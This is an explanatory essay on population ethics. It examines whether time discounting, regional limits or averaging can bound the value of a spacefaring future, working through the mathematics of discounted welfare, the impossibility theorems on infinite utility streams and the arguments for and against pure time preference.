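# Time discounting, regional limits and averaging as ways to bound the value of the future

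## Linear and bounded theories of value

A theory of value, which philosophers also call an axiology, ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. Population ethics is the branch that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, or with the same people at different levels of welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. The best-known theory in the field is total utilitarianism, according to which one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of welfare. That sum has no upper limit, and doubling the number of equally happy people always makes an outcome twice as good.

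Whether value grows linearly matters most for the very long run, because a civilisation that spread beyond the solar system could contain vastly more lives than Earth ever has. Several changes to the linear theory might put a ceiling on the value of such a future, including discounting later welfare, limiting how value adds up across separate regions of the universe, and averaging welfare instead of summing it. Judging these changes requires a scale for the value of an outcome and a clear definition of a ceiling.

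### How gambles fix the scale

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) describes a population by the number of people at each welfare level. A value function V assigns a number to every population, and population X is better than population Y exactly when V(X) is greater than V(Y). For total utilitarianism, V is the sum of everyone's welfare, so a population of ten people at welfare 3 and five at welfare 2 has a value of 40.

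This condition concerns only how a theory ranks outcomes, and a ranking does not determine whether value has an upper bound. Let T be total welfare, and suppose for simplicity that it is never negative. For any positive constant k, the function T/(T + k) ranks outcomes exactly as T does, but it stays below 1 however large T becomes.

Choices between gambles reveal more than an ordering, as Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the method to whole futures. They give human extinction the value 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, the value 1. Any other future has the value p if getting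 it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future that is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction has the value 0.3. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, calls a future worth at least 0.5 "mostly great" and one worth at least 0.9 "near-best".

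The method works only if the ranking of gambles meets four conditions. Any two gambles must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive. It must also be continuous, so that a middling outcome is always exactly as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. Finally, it must satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Some theories violate these conditions, for instance by treating certain outcomes as incomparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such theories aside without calling them unreasonable.

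At this scale, T and T/(T + k) can rank options differently. Suppose one option gives a total of k for certain, and another is a coin toss between nothing and 4k. If value is T, the coin toss is worth 2k, twice as much as the certain option. If value is T/(T + k), the coin toss is worth 0.4 and the certain option 0.5.

One can object that a scale built from gambles measures caution about risk as well as goodness. Someone might turn down the coin toss because it is risky, while still believing that 4k is four times as good as k. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed a version of this objection against John Harsanyi, who had used von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to argue for utilitarianism. They said Harsanyi had never connected the numbers derived from gambles with well-being. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi,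 partly by denying that there is a precise, independent quantity of well-being that those numbers could misrepresent. Anyone who sides with Sen and Weymark can accept a bounded scale for gambles and still hold that goodness itself is unbounded.

### Linear, concave, bounded and separable

A theory is linear when the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available (matter, energy, space and time). Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Once a civilisation has found the best way to turn resources into welfare, it can do the same thing twice with twice the resources. The proportion is only approximate, because specialisation and trade can make a larger society more productive per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such effects to level out at very large scales, where the universe is much the same everywhere. Critical-level theories, which sum the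 amount by which each life's welfare exceeds a fixed level, are linear for the same reason. Linearity describes the value of resources when they are put to their best use, so a civilisation could still have vast resources and waste them.

A value function is concave when each equal addition adds no more than the one before it, and strictly concave when each adds less. With T/(T + k), the first k of welfare adds 1/2, the next k adds 1/6 and the one after that 1/12. A theory is bounded when no possible outcome exceeds some fixed amount of value, which in this example is 1. A strictly concave function can still be unbounded. The logarithm of T grows ever more slowly, since each tenfold increase in T adds the same amount, but it eventually passes any number. A ceiling on good outcomes also does not imply a floor under bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two theories with the same ceiling,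 where one puts the worst feasible future at −1 and the other puts it at −10,000.

Separability is the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. In Tarsney and Thomas's notation, if Z is a group of people who exist either way, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Total utilitarianism satisfies separability because Z adds the same sum to both sides. Average utilitarianism violates it. That theory ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so adding a life at welfare 3 improves a world where everyone else is at 2 but worsens one where everyone else is at 4.

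Tarsney and Thomas show how much the ranking of options can depend on whether a theory is linear or bounded. Suppose ten billion people exist, all at welfare 1, and the choice is between raising all of them to 2 and creating some number of new people at 1.5. On total utilitarianism, creating the new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On average utilitarianism, raising the existing people is better however many new people there could be, because it brings the average to 2, while adding the new people always leaves it below 1.5.

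MacAskill (2026) writes in *The Saturation View* that almost any theory other than the total and critical-level ones violates separability. This is a slight overstatement, because prioritarian theories, which sum welfare after giving extra weight to the worse off, also satisfy separability on Tarsney and Thomas's definitions. With a bounded function such as T/(T + k), value is separable when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain. If we add a group of unaffected people whose welfare totals 4k to the earlier coin toss example, the sure thing is worth about 0.833 and the coin toss about 0.844. This reverses their ranking, although nothing has changed for anyone the choice affects. This is why populations elsewhere in the universe matter so much for bounded theories.

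### What it means for value to have a limit

The statement that the value of the future is limited can mean any of three claims, which discussions often fail to distinguish. The *ceiling claim* is that no possible world, whatever its size or laws of nature, exceeds some fixed value. The *physical claim* is that the laws of nature limit what humanity could achieve. The *small-share claim* is that a small share of the resources within reach would be enough to secure most of the value within reach.

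We can probably affect only a finite part of the universe, whether value is linear or bounded. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that left Earth today would only ever reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls this sphere the affectable universe, since it contains everything that something leaving Earth could ever reach or influence. He calculates that it holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. In *A Map of the Universe*, Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues estimate that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within Ord's range.

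A civilisation may be able to settle far less matter than light can reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much. The reachable sphere also shrinks by about three galaxies for every year of delay.

*Universal Limits on Computation*, by Krauss and Starkman, uses the accelerating expansion of the universe to derive a limit on how much information any civilisation could ever store and process, even given infinite time. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value any decision could produce is also finite, whatever one's theory of value. For economic value, they point out that growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply world output by about 10⁸⁶⁰, while the volume of space that anything can reach from Earth grows at most with the cube of the time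 elapsed. For value more broadly, they rely on the finite amount of information that matter can hold and on the assumption that minds are physical, so that physical limits also apply to how much value any being can place on outcomes.

Physical limits on achievable value do not make a linear theory bounded. Total utilitarianism still implies that a larger universe could contain more value, which matters if the physics is uncertain. Ord warns that his limits may not hold if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, and Sandberg and Manheim concede that they cannot justify giving zero probability to their assumptions being wrong. On a linear theory, even a small probability that much more value is achievable can greatly affect how a gamble is evaluated, because the possible gain has no maximum.

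Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear theory, that discovery raised the estimate of the greatest achievable value more than a billionfold, while on a theory with a low upper bound it left the estimate almost unchanged.

So the dispute is over the ceiling claim and the small-share claim, and a theory can satisfy either without the other. The table illustrates this with four ways of valuing n flourishing solar systems. It assumes that there are 10²² stars within reach, the round figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use, and that each could support one such system. For each way of valuing them, it gives the share of the greatest achievable value that one system, or one average galaxy, would secure.

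| Value of n flourishing systems | Ceiling? | One system | One average galaxy | Systems needed for half the achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | No | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 20 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| log₁₀(1 + n) | No | 1.4% | 53% | 10¹¹ |
| n/(n + 10²²) | Yes | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10 billion | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| n/(n + ¼) | Yes | 80% | Over 99.99% | A quarter of one |

The logarithm is unbounded, yet a civilisation could achieve half of the value available to it with only a hundred billion star systems, fewer than there are stars in the Milky Way. The function n/(n + 10²²) is bounded, but a civilisation would need a third of all the stars within reach to get halfway to the best it could do, so in practice it behaves much like a linear theory. Of the three, only n/(n + ¼) is bounded and also reaches half of its achievable value with a small share of the available resources, because its constant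 is tiny compared with them.

The distinction matters for the argument that preventing existential catastrophe should be the sole priority because likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an upper bound on value as one possible reason to expect such a split, but finds it inadequate. Most surviving futures could come close to the bound only if it were low, and a theory with the third function in the table doesn't support the argument at all.

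### One solar system or twenty billion galaxies

On a linear theory, even a magnificent future could achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because the affectable universe is so large. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future if the other galaxies were put to no especially good use. The fraction would still be negligible if the estimated number of stars or galaxies were off by a factor of ten in either direction.

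Most people judge the future very differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that stays within the solar system: a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, and at peace, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise, with very little suffering among animals or artificial beings. It is natural to think that such a future would be most of what anyone could hope for. To illustrate how bounded theories might treat it, they give it a value of 0.8, the same as the figure for one solar system in the last row of the table.

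Gambles show how far apart the two verdicts are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the utopia is worth one part in 10²² of a near-best future, the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷. This implication leads many philosophers to look for a bound. A linear theorist has to say that the gamble is better, but need not recommend taking it, since there may also be a moral rule against imposing such risks.

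It is less clear how much weight the common judgement deserves. People are often insensitive to scale even when it plainly matters, such as when they decide how much they would pay for charitable programmes of different sizes, and nobody has much intuitive grasp of the difference between one galaxy and a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that good futures seem nearly ideal partly because people always imagine that the next attainable improvement will deliver most of what they need. These are reasons to distrust the intuition that one solar system is nearly enough, though they do not show that the linear answer is right. At most, the intuition supports the small-share claim, and it is little evidence on whether there is a fixed value that no possible world could exceed.

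Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources may produce far more value than almost all others. They conclude that, on a linear theory, a civilisation must control most of the resources within reach and use them in something close to the best way to succeed. If value has a low upper bound, a large civilisation can make up for inefficient use through its size, provided the bad things it creates do not cancel the good.

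Pure time discounting gives welfare less weight the later it comes, so even an endless run of good years might add up to a finite total. A regional limit caps the value of each causal region separately, so value elsewhere does not count toward the cap here. A causal region is a part of the universe whose events can influence one another but nothing outside it. Averaging replaces the sum of welfare with its mean, so adding more people at the existing average leaves the value of the world unchanged. The same three questions apply to each approach. Does it produce a bound at all? Does that bound support the ceiling claim, the small-share claim or both? Is there any reason to accept the approach other than a wish for the value of the future to be limited?

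## How discounting later welfare keeps a total finite

A discount function D(t) sets how much a unit of welfare counts if it comes t years from now. In the most common version, D(t) = e^(−δt), the weight falls at a constant rate δ. If δ is 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts 37% as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now less than 0.005% as much.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the standard formula, which sums the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, multiplies that sum by the discount factor D(t), and adds up the results over time. People alive at the same moment count equally. When population sizes differ, the formula is therefore total utilitarianism with welfare weighted by when it occurs.

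### A constant flow of welfare

Suppose a civilisation produces w units of welfare every year forever. Without discounting, the total after T years is wT, which grows without limit. With exponential discounting at rate δ, the total is (w/δ)(1 − e^(−δT)), which approaches w/δ as T grows. At 1% a year, the endless future is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years.

The first 99% of that value arrives by time T, where e^(−δT) = 0.01. This gives T = 4.6/δ, or about 460 years. All the welfare after that date adds only as much to the total as one year of the present flow.

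Even if the flow of welfare varies from year to year, the discounted total cannot exceed M/δ as long as welfare in any one year never exceeds some maximum M. Without discounting, as Greaves points out, such a maximum does not put an upper bound on the sum. For some streams, such as one that alternates forever between +1 and −1, the undiscounted sum does not converge.

### Expansion at close to the speed of light

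The welfare flow of a civilisation that spreads through space has no fixed maximum. If the civilisation expands in every direction at nearly the speed of light, after t years it fills a sphere with a radius of about t light years. The welfare flow grows in proportion to the sphere's volume, so we can write it as at³, where a depends on how densely stars are packed and how much welfare each one supports.

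The discounted total is the integral of at³e^(−δt) from now to infinity. Each integration by parts lowers the power of t by one, and the three steps give the factors 3/δ, 2/δ and 1/δ. The remaining integral of e^(−δt) is 1/δ, so the total is 6a/δ⁴. It is finite because e^(−δt) eventually falls faster than any power of t rises.

The discounted flow rises until t = 3/δ and then declines. Half of the total value arrives within about 3.7/δ years and 99% within about 10/δ years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the flow peaks after 300 years and 99% of the value arrives within about 1,000. At 0.1%, 99% arrives within about 10,000 years, too soon for the civilisation to have reached most of the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light years across. Cutting the discount rate to a tenth multiplies the expanding civilisation's total value by 10,000, compared with 10 for a constant flow.

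The calculation assumes that expansion begins today, that stars are evenly spread, and that each star supports its full share of welfare from the moment settlers arrive and continues forever. All three assumptions favour expansion. Real ships would be slower, and settlements would take time to grow. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light years thick, so beyond that distance the number of stars within reach grows more like t² than t³. Eventually the accelerating expansion of space stops this growth. The calculation also assumes that each star's yield never improves. Better technology could raise the total, but the total stays finite as long as yields rise no faster than some power of t.

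The small-share claim is true at a discount rate of 1%. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun, and at that density about 17 million stars lie within 1,000 light years. Settling those stars would secure 99% of the achievable value at this discount rate, although they are only about one in 600 trillion of the 10²² stars within reach.

However, a single flourishing solar system would still secure only about one part in 100,000 of the total value. The other stars within reach are together worth 6a/δ³ times as much as the home system, where a now counts stars. The two would be equal only if δ were about 46% a year. Slower ships raise the home system's share, but only to about 1% of the total at a tenth of the speed of light and a 1% discount rate. So discounting at the rates economists usually discuss makes distant galaxies nearly irrelevant, but it doesn't support the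 intuition that one solar system is almost enough.

### When the discounted total is infinite

Exponential discounting fails to give a finite total if welfare grows exponentially at or above the discount rate δ. If the flow of welfare starts at w and grows at a rate g below δ, the total is w/(δ − g). With δ at 1%, growth of 0.9% makes the future ten times as valuable as one with a constant flow. Growth of 1% makes every year count as much as the first, so the total is infinite. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) express the condition in terms of population, which must grow slowly enough for its discounted total to be finite.

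Expansion through space cannot sustain exponential growth forever, but a temporary period of fast growth can still make the discounted total far larger. Suppose welfare grows at 2% a year for 1,000 years and then stays constant. At a discount rate of 1%, this future is worth about 44,000 times as much as one with no growth, and half of its value comes after the growth has stopped.

A discount function can also fall too slowly to keep the total finite. With D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^p, where k and p are positive constants, the annual discount rate starts at pk and declines towards zero. When p is 1, this is the hyperbolic function that psychologists often use to describe impatience, and even a constant flow has an infinite discounted total. If the flow grows as t³, the discounted flow is roughly proportional to t^(3−p) for large t, so its total is finite only if p exceeds 4.

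Above that threshold the total is finite, but it can take a very long time to accumulate. With p = 5 and k = 0.002, the discount rate starts at 1% a year, as in the earlier example, but under t³ growth 99% of the value takes about 200,000 years to accumulate instead of 1,000. Two people who agree about how to weigh the next few decades can therefore disagree about whether the rest of the galaxy matters.

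Some defenders of discounting propose a discount function that never drops below a fixed positive value. If every unit of future welfare counts for at least 1% as much as a unit today, the discounted total is at least 1% of the undiscounted total, so it is infinite whenever the undiscounted total is.

| Discount function | Constant flow a | Expanding flow at³ | Exponential growth ae^(gt), with g above 0 |
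|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−δt) | a/δ | 6a/δ⁴ | a/(δ − g) if g is below δ, otherwise infinite |
| 1/(1 + kt)^p | a/(k(p − 1)) if p exceeds 1, otherwise infinite | 6a/(k⁴(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)(p − 4)) if p exceeds 4, otherwise infinite | Infinite |
| Any function with a positive floor | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

### Why a finite total is not a ceiling

Each formula in the table is proportional to a. If stars were twice as common, or each supported twice as many people, the discounted total would double. Discounting alone therefore doesn't satisfy the ceiling claim, which is that no possible world has a value above some fixed limit.

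Discounting limits how value adds up over time, but not across space or people. Welfare today has a weight of 1 whatever the discount rate, and nothing in the theory limits how many people could exist today. A world with 10³⁰ happy people this year has ten billion times the value of one with 10²⁰ if neither has any later inhabitants. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many people now, the total is infinite before any discounting.

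Discounting gives a ceiling only if the welfare possible at each date is also limited, and that limit does not grow too quickly. A limit that comes only from the laws of physics supports the physical claim, not the ceiling claim. Discounted total utilitarianism is still a linear theory.

### Earth's clock and the traveller's clock

The expansion example measured time on Earth. Clocks on a fast ship run slower relative to Earth, so the weight of the travellers' welfare depends on which clock the discount function uses. A ship that travels 10,000 light years at 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 10,010 years by Earth's clocks and about 448 years by its own. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the welfare of the people who arrive has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ on Earth's clock and about 0.01 on the ship's.

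The choice of clock can decide whether the total is bounded at all. Suppose settlers continue to discount by their ship's clock after they arrive. If ships travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, the discounted value of the whole expansion is about 11,000 times what it would be on Earth's clock. This factor grows without limit as the ships' speed approaches that of light, because the time that passes on board during a journey of any given length shrinks towards zero. Discounting by travellers' time therefore caps the value of expansion only if ships have a maximum speed below that of light.

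Discounting by travellers' time also has odd implications when people meet. If one twin stays on Earth while the other makes a long, fast journey, the traveller returns much younger. If the twins then have identical headaches while sitting at the same table, the traveller's headache counts for more because less time has passed for her since the trip began. It is hard to see why the badness of a headache should depend on the route someone took to reach the table.

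Discounting welfare by date requires a way to date distant events, and relativity alone does not determine which events in distant places happen at the same time. On the usual definition of simultaneity, Earth's motion around the Sun shifts the moment in the Andromeda galaxy that is simultaneous with now by about 200 years in each direction over the course of a year. At an annual discount rate of 1%, the weight of welfare at a given moment there would vary by a factor of more than 50. Cosmologists use a natural alternative called cosmic time, which is the time on a clock that moves along with the average expansion of the universe. It gives every event a single date, and clocks on Earth nearly agree with it.

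Cosmic time avoids those swings and keeps the total finite for the expanding civilisation, but nothing in anyone's experience gives a reason to choose it over other clocks. The crew in the example live through 448 years, and discounting by cosmic time gives their welfare at the end almost no weight. Someone who thinks discounting reflects how remote people are from us may accept this. Anyone who thinks it reflects people's impatience about their own futures has more reason to use the ship's clock, but discounting by that clock no longer bounds the total.

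### Theorems about infinite streams

Some economists have argued that anyone who wants a coherent way to compare infinite futures must discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with an example it attributes to David Gale. People have a cake that never spoils, and they must divide it among infinitely many dates. Each extra bite adds less welfare than the one before, so dividing the cake more evenly is always an improvement. But the only perfectly even division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan. There is therefore no best plan unless later welfare is discounted. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption and the discount rate δ is 1%, for instance, the best plan is to eat 1% of the remaining cake each year.

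The theorems concern infinite streams of numbers, one for each generation's welfare. *Equal treatment* means that swapping the welfare levels of different generations doesn't change how good a stream is. *Sensitivity to every improvement*, which economists call the strong Pareto principle, means that a stream becomes better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

A small example shows why sensitivity and equal treatment conflict. Compare the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which differs only in that the second generation has 1 instead of 0. Sensitivity implies that the second stream is better. Yet both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn either into the other by rearranging the generations. Equal treatment therefore implies that they are equally good.

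Requiring equal treatment only when finitely many generations trade places avoids this contradiction, because no finite set of swaps turns one of the example streams into the other. Economists call this weaker requirement finite anonymity. The theorems show that problems remain even under this condition.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, added continuity, the requirement that small changes to a stream make only small differences to its value. He used two definitions of a small change. Under the first, a change is small if no single period changes by much. Under the second, based on the product topology, a change is small if the old and new streams nearly agree over a long initial stretch, whatever happens afterwards. Continuity in the second sense already gives little weight to the distant future. A stream with a million generations at 0 and endless bliss afterwards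 is very close to one with every generation at 0, so the two must have nearly the same value.

The result is more troubling on the first definition, because continuity in that sense has no obvious bias towards the present. Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete and transitive ranking can combine this kind of continuity with sensitivity and finite anonymity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry concludes that any continuous and sensitive value function must build in discounting. This goes slightly too far, because a function could give the second generation twice the weight of the first and then halve the weight with each later generation. Such a function would treat generations unequally without steadily favouring earlier welfare.

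In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that the conflict arises even without assuming continuity. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) uses their result in this form: a function that assigns a real number to every stream and is sensitive to every improvement cannot satisfy finite anonymity.

A proof needs only streams of zeros and ones. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number z between 0 and 1, we then construct a stream in which generation n has welfare 1 if the nth fraction is less than z, and 0 otherwise. A larger z gives infinitely many more generations a welfare of 1. If we raise one more generation in the stream for z from 0 to 1, the new stream has a higher value by sensitivity, so there is a gap between the values of the two streams.

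The improved stream is still worse than the stream for any larger z. If the extra 1 is in a place where the larger-z stream has a 0, we can use finite anonymity to swap it into a place where that stream has a 1 and the smaller-z stream has a 0. The larger-z stream is then better for infinitely many generations and worse for none. So every z has a gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of z, so no such function exists.

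The theorems so far rule out equal treatment, but they do not show that the weights must fall at a constant rate. That form of discounting comes from Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, who set out conditions on a planner's value function. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- **Continuity:** a small change in the stream never causes a jump in its value.
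- **Sensitivity:** some change to the first period alone makes a difference to the value.
- **Non-complementarity:** the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later streams doesn't depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams begin with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
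- **Boundedness:** there is a best stream and a worst stream.

Koopmans proved that these conditions imply impatience for broad classes of streams, meaning that it is better for the greater of two benefits to come first. The familiar discounted sum also requires assuming that the values of different periods add together.

Asheim and colleagues explain why stationarity has this effect. If the present generation matters at all, it gets some share of the total weight, which leaves less for later generations. Stationarity means that the next generation is weighted against its own future in the same way. In the additive case, the weights therefore decline exponentially. If the first generation gets 1% of the weight, the second gets 1% of the remaining 99%, the third gets 1% of what is left after that, and so on.

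The same argument has a less welcome consequence, known as "dictatorship of the present". Asheim and colleagues prove that a continuous, stationary function that is sensitive to every improvement leads to it, at least among streams in which welfare settles towards some level. When such a function ranks one stream above another, there is a finite date after which no change in welfare could reverse the ranking. Suppose that welfare ranges from 0 to 1 and the value function is a discounted sum with δ at 1% a year. Then 240 years at 0.6 followed by an eternity at 0 is better than 240 years at 0.5 followed by an eternity at 1.

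A function proposed by Graciela Chichilnisky in 1996 avoids this result by giving up stationarity. It takes a weighted average of the discounted sum and the level that welfare approaches in the long run. Because welfare lies between 0 and 1 in this framework, the value stays bounded even though the distant future keeps a fixed share of the weight.

### How much the theorems support a bound

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought Koopmans had given a "crushing answer" to anyone who wanted to weigh all generations equally. As Chichilnisky and colleagues report, Arrow restated the argument with an investment that turns each unit the first generation sacrifices into a small gain for every later generation. Without discounting, it would always be better for the first generation to sacrifice more, until it had given up almost everything.

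Koopmans may not have meant his result to apply to ethics. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote his explanation that he was trying to define impatience and gave the consumer an infinite future to avoid complications about ageing and death. They also cite a personal communication in which Diamond argued that results of this kind should not settle whether to discount the welfare of future generations. But the mathematics is the same whether the numbers in a stream describe periods of one life or successive generations, so this history doesn't refute Arrow's argument.

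The size of the discount rate is a bigger problem for using the theorems to limit the value of the future. Greaves cites Partha Dasgupta's point that, even if the technical difficulties justify a positive rate, an arbitrarily small one would be enough. At her example rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, 99% of the value of a constant flow would take more than 10¹⁰² years to arrive. The total would be finite, but over any period in which stars still shine, the theory would be practically indistinguishable from undiscounted total utilitarianism. The formal case therefore supports, at most, finite totals for endless streams, and it provides no reason to accept the small-share claim.

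The theorems also limit each generation's welfare before any discounting. Asheim and colleagues restrict it to the range from 0 to 1, and Koopmans's fifth condition requires a best possible stream. A civilisation whose total welfare grows as t³ fits this framework only if a bounded function first compresses each generation's total. The compression then sets the ceiling on each generation, and the discounting only keeps the sum over generations finite.

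Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that we need not assume an infinite future. If each person's welfare has upper and lower limits, and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, then the expected undiscounted total is finite. They weight each generation by the probability that it will exist. If humanity faces a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction, these probabilities fall exactly like an exponential discount function with δ = 0.1%, and the formula 6a/δ⁴ gives the expected value of the expanding civilisation.

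This approach discounts later people only for the chance that they will never exist, so it is not pure time discounting. It bounds the expected value of the future but not the value itself. If the civilisation survived for a billion years, its welfare would count in full, so the value of the best outcomes would still be unbounded.

### Ranking futures without a numerical total

Another reply is that we can rank infinite futures without assigning them numbers. When Frank Ramsey studied in 1928 how much a country should save, he began without discounting. He assumed that welfare has a maximum, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each period falls short of it. If welfare approaches Bliss quickly enough, the total shortfall is finite even though total welfare is not. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, Sukhamoy Chakravarty showed in 1962 that these sums can also fail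 to converge.

Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a more general solution in 1965, known as the overtaking criterion. It compares the running totals of undiscounted welfare in two streams, from the start to some date T, as T moves later. One stream is at least as good as the other if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. The total over all generations doesn't have to be finite for either stream. With (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), the first stream's running total is higher by 1 from the second generation onwards, so the first stream is better. The criterion satisfies sensitivity and finite anonymity, the latter because the running totals agree again once the last of the swapped generations has passed.

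The drawback is that many streams become incomparable. Consider (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). The running totals of the first are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and those of the second are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The stream with the higher total changes every period, so neither permanently overtakes the other. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* points out that this weakens what it means for a plan to be best. A plan may be optimal in the sense that no other plan beats it, without being better than every alternative.

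The overtaking criterion also still slightly favors earlier welfare. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first stream's running total is sometimes ahead and never behind. Asheim and colleagues cite a proof by Dutta that any ranking that can compare these two streams, satisfies stationarity and is sensitive to every improvement must place the first higher.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking can compare every pair of streams and still treat generations equally if one relaxes the continuity condition, as Greaves notes, but the proof doesn't provide a formula for such a ranking. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved that no function assigning a number to each stream preserves the overtaking criterion's rankings, whichever definition of closeness one uses.

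Incomparable streams also cannot be placed on the scale Moorhouse and MacAskill build from gambles, so they have no value on it to compare with a ceiling.

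## Whether later welfare should count for less

The theorems about infinite streams cannot justify a discount rate as high as 1% a year. Justifying such a rate requires an ethical reason why a happy year of life should matter less because it comes later. Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that philosophers were "nearly unanimous in rejecting" pure time discounting. Economists are more divided, and a few philosophers have recently defended something close to pure time discounting.

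### Wealth and extinction risk

Economists who evaluate climate policy usually give a future benefit less weight than a present one of the same size. They calculate the annual rate with the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

The rate r applies to consumption, meaning the goods and services people enjoy, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption falls as people get richer. Only δ is pure time discounting. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) explains r and δ as thresholds. An investment has to return more than r in extra consumption to improve the outcome, while a policy that shifts welfare from this year to next has to return more than δ in welfare.

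Suppose δ is zero, η is 1.5 and consumption per person grows by 2% a year, so r is 3%. After a century people are about seven times richer, and an extra dollar adds only a twentieth as much to someone's welfare as it does now. The future dollar counts for less because it adds less welfare, but the same amount of welfare counts equally at both dates. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year instead, r would be −1.5% and a future dollar would count for more than a present one.

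Some people would go further and give less weight to the welfare of later people because they will probably be better off. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, treat this concern for equality as a reason for a positive δ, but it is a reason to favour the worse off, whenever they live. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some future people will be poor even if most are rich, and that it would be wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those contemporaries should carry most of the burden of helping. They may be right about who should help, but that doesn't make the poor people's suffering less bad.

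The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is another reason to discount. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of human extinction. At that rate humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century and 37% of surviving the next thousand years. The economist William Nordhaus, a prominent critic of the review, used 1.5%. Welfare a century from now has a weight of about 0.90 on Stern's figure and 0.23 on Nordhaus's.

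Like the survival probabilities that Chichilnisky and colleagues use, Stern's figure lowers only the expected value of the future, not the value of any future that actually happens. It also covers only the background risk of extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that if a policy changes the chance of extinction, we should count that change among the policy's harms or benefits, not in the discount rate.

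A case for pure discounting therefore has to hold wealth, welfare and probability fixed and vary only the date.

### The case for treating all dates alike

Ramsey included δ in his analysis but thought it should ideally be zero. He called pure discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou similarly attributed it to a defect in people's "telescopic faculty". But Beard and Kaczmarek quote another piece in which Ramsey remarked that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, though the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing".

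Simon Caney, a political philosopher, gives an argument that doesn't depend on any claim about psychology. We can set it out in four steps:

1. Public decisions should give people's interests equal weight unless those people differ in some morally relevant way.
2. A person's place in time is not morally relevant. Living later does not make anyone less deserving, make their needs less pressing or lower their moral status.
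3. Pure time discounting gives some people's welfare less weight only because of its date.
4. So public decisions should not use pure time discounting.

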